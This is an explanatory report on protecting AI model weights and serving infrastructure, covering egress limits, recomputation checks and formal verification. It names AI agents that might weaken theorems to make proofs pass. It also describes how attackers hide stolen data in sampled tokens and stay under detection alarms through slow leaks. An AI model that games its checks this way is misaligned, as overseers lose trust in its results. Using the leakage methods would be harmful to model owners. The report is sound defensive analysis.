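An operator that can't lower the limit any further can try to reduce the share of each answer that an attacker can use to hide data. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a token, a short piece of text, partly at random. If the random numbers come from a known seed, a second computer with the same model and prompt should pick almost the same tokens. Small differences in arithmetic occasionally change which token is picked, and an attacker can hide data only where such a difference would be believable.

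Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server that repeats the calculation and flags answers that differ too much from its own results. Checking a finished answer is faster than generating it because the server can process all the tokens at once. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could hide in the answers by more than 99.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

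The proofs establish mathematical limits on what an attacker can hide under stated assumptions, but they don't verify the server's code. The server needs the decrypted weights and the software to run the model, so it is much larger than a limiter. The server should use different software from the serving engine, since one flaw could otherwise defeat both.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the alarm so that an operator can check it after every answer without accumulating false alarms. The alarm quickly caught attackers who didn't use the random seed, but some who used it went undetected for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. The paper concludes that such slow leaks can still reveal small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but a 32-byte key would take only about 8,500.

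### Egress limits in use and in draft standards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these egress limits as preliminary and experimental. Unusual traffic can also trigger a block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations above for its systems.

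The company also said that the work had forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which is useful even if the limit never stops a theft. These protections were not meant to stop state-backed attackers who specifically target Anthropic. The report says that weights may eventually need to stay on networks with no outside connection.

The SL5 draft describes a main network with no external connections, containing smaller "weight enclaves" for the machines that use the most sensitive models. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so the limit should hold even if an attack goes unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a particular speed, but say operators should choose one based on the size of the model and how long a thief would be willing to wait.

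They also say it assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. To keep outputs small, the enclave could remove the model's intermediate reasoning or send out only a summary. It could also send a plan for an experiment to a less capable model outside, which would carry it out.

Training is harder to do under such a limit. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, and two enclaves would need years to exchange one terabyte at 10 kilobytes a second. The draft doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, and staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites impractical.

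RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers designed only to run finished models and divided into strictly separated zones, which are connected by data diodes and formally verified protocols. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. An incoming diode can't carry anything back out, but an outgoing diode still needs a speed limit because stolen weights could leave the same way the model's answers do.

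A protocol proof could show, for example, that a zone accepts only correctly formed messages and never sends a reply along the wrong route. It wouldn't rule out stolen data in an allowed message. RAND says these centres could be built today with "proven technologies", meaning established ones, and recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes. Because their software would be fixed and their connections limited, RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

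| Measure | What it relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | Hardware, firmware and all software in the protected machine | On sale; physical attacks are out of scope |
| Anthropic's egress limits | Network controls and monitoring | In use in 2025, described as preliminary |
| SL5 enclave limit | Hardware that caps outgoing speed | Draft requirement |
| RAND's one-way links | Physical design of the link | Established technology in a proposed design |
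| RAND's protocols between zones | Formal verification | Proposed |
| Recomputing answers | A second copy of the model and statistical tests | Research on open models |

### Tampering inside the limit

An attacker who wants to damage a model doesn't need to send much data out. A compromised framework can change the weights in memory, replace an answer with one of the same length, or alter gradients during training. In each case, the amount of traffic through the limiter would be normal.

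Recomputing the serving engine's answers on a verification server with a clean copy of the weights can catch some tampering, because altered weights should start to produce different answers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the same check can find ordinary bugs. It would miss the tampering if both machines had loaded the same altered weights, since their answers would match. Comparing the loaded files with a fingerprint of the approved file, kept outside the serving machines, would show whether they had loaded the right one.

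Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular answer came from a particular model. According to Rinberg and colleagues, these take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of LLaMA 2, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

Training has no approved final file to compare against, but an operator could repeat a random 1% of training steps on separate machines and compare the gradients. An attacker who altered 100 steps would have a 37% chance of avoiding every check, and one who altered 500 would have less than a 1% chance. This works only if the attacker can't predict which steps the operator will repeat, and if the changes to the gradients are larger than the normal differences between two runs.

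Repeating a training step on a second machine also can't detect poisoned data, because both machines would correctly compute gradients from the same bad examples. The SL5 draft requires laboratories to isolate and screen outside data, but Thiergart and colleagues say reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem.

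## Is proof a good use of a security budget?

Proof is a good use of money for a small component that runs on many machines and rarely changes, but a poor one for a serving engine that changes constantly. Most operators also have cheaper work to do first, because patching, network rules and better credential handling would have prevented more of the known break-ins than proof would. AI is making proofs cheaper to write, but people still have to decide what to prove.

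### What a proof costs

The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, according to Heiser, not counting work on reusable tools. That is about 770 lines of C verified per person-year. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the proof would cost $3.3 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on data centres but a lot for a GPU cloud with a few hundred servers.

Heiser writes that this was no more than developers usually spend on high-assurance software that has no proof. He also says that only a highly reusable component can justify the expense. A proof costs the same whether the code runs on one server or a million, so AWS can spread the cost of the Nitro proof over every Graviton5 machine it rents out. In *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the Amazon scientist Byron Cook estimates that the Nitro team had about one formal-methods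 specialist for each engineer. If he is right, the proof roughly doubled the number of people on the project.

Some later proofs have been shorter per line of code. seL4 needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) puts the figure at just over five for CompCert, a verified C compiler. The Anvil controllers for Kubernetes had a ratio similar to CompCert's, but they are small, and their developers proved less about them than the seL4 team proved about its kernel.

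Proof effort also grows with the square of the size of the specification. Verifying a program with a specification ten times the size of seL4's would take 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years. Dividing the program into ten equal, independent parts would reduce that to 110 person-years, but Heiser calls this sort of saving highly optimistic because the parts would need extra specifications for how they fit together.

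A proved kernel can make the software that runs on it easier to verify. Most components of LionsOS, a small operating system that runs on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code, and engineers can verify each one separately because seL4 stops them from interfering with one another. Heiser reports that early attempts suggest automated verification is feasible, and he expects a full proof of LionsOS in 2027.

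Proof schedules are hard to predict. Donaldson writes that people working on a proof never know how close they are to the end, because a small gap found late can force changes throughout. Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with two partners, set out to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. Ahman et al. described its successes and failures almost a decade later.

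An operator who adopts an existing proved kernel pays none of these costs directly, since seL4 and its proofs are free. The operator pays instead to build a system on top. Heiser says that most successful seL4 deployments involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of the creators' university. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists lack of adoption, missing tools and cost as the three main reasons why verified code is uncommon.

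### Keeping a proof up to date

Donaldson cites one seL4 change that shows how much work it takes to maintain a proof. The developers added reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message it has received. Verifying the kernel again took them about a person-year. Twelve changes of that size in a year would take more work than the original proof.

When engineers change verified code, the amount they have to prove again depends on whether they change an operation's contract, meaning its precondition and postcondition. If they rewrite the operation's code but keep the contract, they need to prove only that operation again, because every other proof that relies on the contract still holds. If they change the contract, they have to check everything that uses it.

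This favours a component like the Nitro Isolation Engine. Its contracts cover basic operations, such as starting a virtual machine, which should rarely change. AWS can change how it schedules and places virtual machines as often as it likes, because that code is outside the engine.

A serving engine has no such stable core. Its developers keep adding support for new models and GPUs, and many of their optimisations affect several parts of the program. For example, prefix caching stores the results computed for the start of one prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way. Adding it would invalidate a proof that each request has its own memory.

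Even trivial edits can break a proof that depends on an automatic solver. Cook says that renaming a variable can turn a three-second check into one that takes 400 seconds or never finishes, because the solver searches in a different order. Donaldson reports that engineers on AWS's verified authorization engine had more of this trouble as the code grew, until it delayed deployments. Such delays are a serious drawback in a component that may need an urgent fix.

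In 1979, the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made upkeep central to their case against verification. They wrote that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification", because real programs keep changing and a modified program might be as hard to verify as the original. The seL4 figures contradict the claim about modified programs, since the new feature took about a year to verify and the original kernel took 11. But a year for one feature still supports their objection to verifying software that changes as often as PyTorch.

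### Cheaper measures and what they depend on

Measures against the most common failures need staff time and discipline more than research, though several still depend on a sound layer below them.

| Measure | Failures it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching | Known flaws in serving engines, container tools and hypervisors | An uncompromised kernel, since an intruder who controls it can undo an update |
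| Network rules that block everything not expressly allowed | Open Ray clusters and exposed Kubernetes agents | The server's kernel, or a switch or network card that tenants can't control |
| Separate management network | Attacks on management controllers over the network | Network equipment, and a block on access from the server itself |
| Short-lived credentials | Stolen keys that attackers use later | Isolation between jobs, and a sound key service |
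| Fewer exposed services | Break-ins from the internet | Nothing, once the service is off |

Network rules are one example of why the lower layer can matter. If the Linux kernel on a shared machine enforces the rules, a tenant who escapes from a container and takes over that kernel can remove them. A tenant confined to a virtual machine can't reach rules that the provider enforces outside it.

The best use of the budget depends on which attack worries the operator. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that an outsider has a 20% chance of breaking into a tenant's serving engine in a year and, once inside, a 25% chance of escaping from the virtual machine. Better patching and fewer exposed services would cut the chance of a break-in to 5%, while a proof would cut the chance of an escape to 1%.

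| What the attacker wants | Neither | Cheaper measures | Proof | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider wants the weights in the engine under attack | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| An outsider wants a neighbour's weights | 5% | 1.25% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| A malicious tenant wants a neighbour's weights | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

The proof has no effect in the first row. The cheaper measures don't help in the third, because a malicious tenant doesn't need to break into a serving engine. The example overstates the proof's value in one way, since it ignores attacks through devices and management controllers. It also slightly understates the value of patching, which would remove known hypervisor flaws as well.

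A security budget could also fund fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of random inputs. Donaldson spent about 12 years mainly on formal methods, including an attempt to prove automatically that GPU programs were free of one type of bug. He then moved to fuzzing because it "just works" on systems with millions of lines of code and finds bugs that developers fix. Fuzzing can't show that no bugs remain, but nobody can yet prove that for PyTorch or a GPU driver either, so the realistic alternative to fuzzing them is usually less testing.

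### The case for proof

Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA programme that put seL4 on a helicopter, doesn't argue for proving everything. In her interview with Cook, she compares today's software to a house where "the doors are open, the windows are open", and says the aim is to close and lock them.

Some protections take little effort to adopt. Fisher counts type checking, which stops a program from treating a number as a function, as a formal method that ordinary programmers already use. Memory-safe languages also rule out a whole class of attacks without requiring anyone to write a proof. Full proofs of correctness are among the formal methods she describes that take the most work, and she thinks seL4 deserved one because so many systems can build on it.

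Her main evidence is the helicopter. The red team broke into the original version after studying it for about six weeks. It then followed the whole redesign, so it knew the new version well, and still couldn't disrupt the flight with two test pilots on board. But besides using a verified kernel, the engineers had divided the software into compartments, required authenticated messages and generated the message-reading code from a formal grammar. The test shows that the whole approach worked, but not how much of the improvement came from the kernel proof.

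According to Cook, Amazon chooses to prove the correctness of parts that customers worry about or that its own engineers find hard to get right, such as encryption, virtualization and access control. AWS's authorization engine makes more than a billion decisions a second, so even a rare mistake could affect many customers. Amazon first defined exactly what its access rules mean, to help customers check their own rules. When customers then asked how they could know that AWS interpreted the rules correctly, Amazon proved that the engine follows the same definition.

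Both speakers have a stake in the subject. Cook's employer sells services based on this work. At the time of the interview, Fisher directed a cybersecurity programme at RAND and was about to head ARIA, a British research funder. Both organisations pay for projects on AI-assisted proof.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, also recommends formal verification. It accepts that proofs can't remove every risk, but argues that verifying the parts people can define precisely would leave AI agents fewer ways to exploit a system. That helps only if attackers would otherwise have exploited those parts. RAND has studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the study.

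### What AI changes

Proofs are slow to write but quick to check automatically, so an AI model can propose thousands of steps while a proof assistant rejects the invalid ones. The model's mistakes waste time and computing power, but they can't make a false theorem pass if the checker works. Donaldson considers the leading models of late 2025 much better than earlier ones, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

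*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one researcher, working with a group of AI agents, built and verified a complete system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified systems of this kind took expert teams years. The researcher is a formal-methods specialist and doesn't claim that others would get the same result. The system's layers were also verified to different degrees, so the five weeks can't be compared directly with seL4's 11 person-years.

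*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports progress on the verification tools themselves. Many of them rely on a solver, a large unproved program, to decide whether a statement is true. AI agents built small verified programs that check the solver's evidence, so Verus users no longer had to trust its solver for the Rust packages tested. Verus was also used to verify VeriSMo, the security module that keeps keys from a guest, so this approach could eventually remove one assumption from proofs of that kind.

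#### HighVoltage

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a more direct test on code that people already use. RAND conceived and funds the project, in which Galois, a formal methods company, and the AI company Math, Inc. aim to verify about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the WireGuard handshake. WireGuard encrypts traffic between computers, including machines in some Kubernetes clusters. During the handshake, two computers identify each other and agree on keys.

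According to WireGuard's *Formal Verification*, researchers had already proved security properties such as key secrecy for a symbolic model of the WireGuard protocol. The C code could still contain a memory error or depart from the design. HighVoltage is meant to show that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe. Galois is using established tools for C in the Rocq proof assistant, while Math, Inc. is attempting the same task in Lean, where the tools are newer.

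At seL4's rate, verifying 1,200 lines would take about a year and a half of one person's time. Galois hopes to need only days or weeks. It promises either a finished proof or a detailed account of what prevented one, and calls both outcomes a win. Only a finished proof would show that the method works on deployed code. The project page listed no result in late August 2026.

A finished proof would cover a tiny part of Linux. The handshake code shares memory with the rest of the kernel, so a flaw in a GPU driver could still let an attacker read the handshake keys.

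#### Keystone and the serving engine

Donaldson's new project, Keystone, funded by ARIA, aims to build a verified system for serving language models, which would hardly have been feasible with earlier methods. He argues that a serving engine has an unusually clear specification for such a large program. The model's next token is a mathematical function of its weights and the text so far, and the engine has to compute that function correctly despite its optimisations.

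Such a proof could also help separate users, because an answer that depends only on the weights and one user's text can't contain anything from another user's prompt. But the specification would have to define which small differences in arithmetic are acceptable, and cover timing. With prefix caching, a faster reply may reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening, even if the answer is correct.

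Keystone has just begun, so it is no reason to delay cheaper protections. If it succeeds, the choice between proving the control plane and leaving the tensor data path unproved will be less stark, but the GPU driver and firmware will still need their own proofs.

AI may reduce the cost of maintaining a proof even more than the cost of writing it. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes. If they can do this routinely, the 1979 argument will be much weaker. Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic methods that explore every state of a program, because better search can't reduce the number of states.

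### Choosing what to prove

A proof assistant can reject an invalid proof, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people needed. Cook calls writing the specification by far the hardest part. His example is a rule that all data "at rest" must be encrypted. Engineers have to decide which kinds of encryption count and what "at rest" means. Data that keeps circulating through a network may never reach a disk, so it could satisfy one reading of the rule and break another.

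Experts also disagree about what a failed proof means. In Cook's experience, if he shows three engineers a suspected bug, one will agree that it is a bug and two will say it could never happen. Often only a working exploit settles the argument.

For an AI cluster, "no tenant can learn another tenant's data" is similarly ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether "data" includes machine names, the amount of GPU time a customer uses, or what a job leaves in GPU memory when it ends. The SemiAnalysis auditors obtained information of the first two kinds without breaking the isolation between virtual machines.

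AI can make this problem worse. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* warns that agents "can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". An agent under pressure to finish might weaken the theorem until it is easy to prove. The project therefore prevented agents from changing the specifications and kept a record of every assumption. Donaldson recommends that people carefully review specifications and test them. He also expects AI to reduce the number of people with deep expertise in formal methods, who are best able to do that review.

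Software can help people check whether they have written what they meant. Amazon sells a service that uses a language model to turn a written policy into logic, then shows the user unusual cases and asks whether the results are what they intended. When someone later asks a question, the service translates it into logic several times and checks that the versions agree. Amazon advertises up to 99% accuracy. That may be enough for questions about employee leave, but if a rule protects model weights, an attacker would search for the cases the service gets wrong.

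### What each operator should pay for

A provider that rents out shared machines has the strongest reason to want a verified hypervisor, because any customer might be malicious. It should still begin with patching, a separate virtual machine for each tenant, and network rules that tenants can't change. After that, a large cloud company can afford to verify its own isolation layer. A small provider would do better to adopt a verified one from a supplier or an open-source project, and to ask whether the proof covers GPU assignment. Until a suitable product has a proof that covers it, money spent on checking IOMMU settings and locking down network cards will probably prevent more harm.

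A laboratory that runs on bare metal gets nothing from a hypervisor proof unless it installs a hypervisor. Its first priorities should be short-lived credentials, control over software packages, fewer exposed services, and checks on firmware left by earlier tenants. If it then has money for proof, the key service and the egress limiter are better choices than a kernel, because both are small and neither has to change whenever the laboratory trains a new model. But if the laboratory runs downloaded models or code written by AI agents on machines near its weights, it has untrusted tenants of its own, and a strong boundary around them is worth paying for.

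A facility built to resist attacks by states can justify spending the most on proof. RAND has proposed inference centres meant to reach the highest of its five security levels for protecting model weights. Attackers at that level can afford a new hypervisor exploit, and ordinary patching doesn't stop an attack that nobody else knows about. RAND wants each centre to have only the features it needs, with formal methods for the most critical components. Because the software would rarely change, the proofs would need little upkeep, but fixes for the unverified serving engine would also arrive slowly. The centre would therefore have to rely more on its one-way links and its limits on outgoing data.
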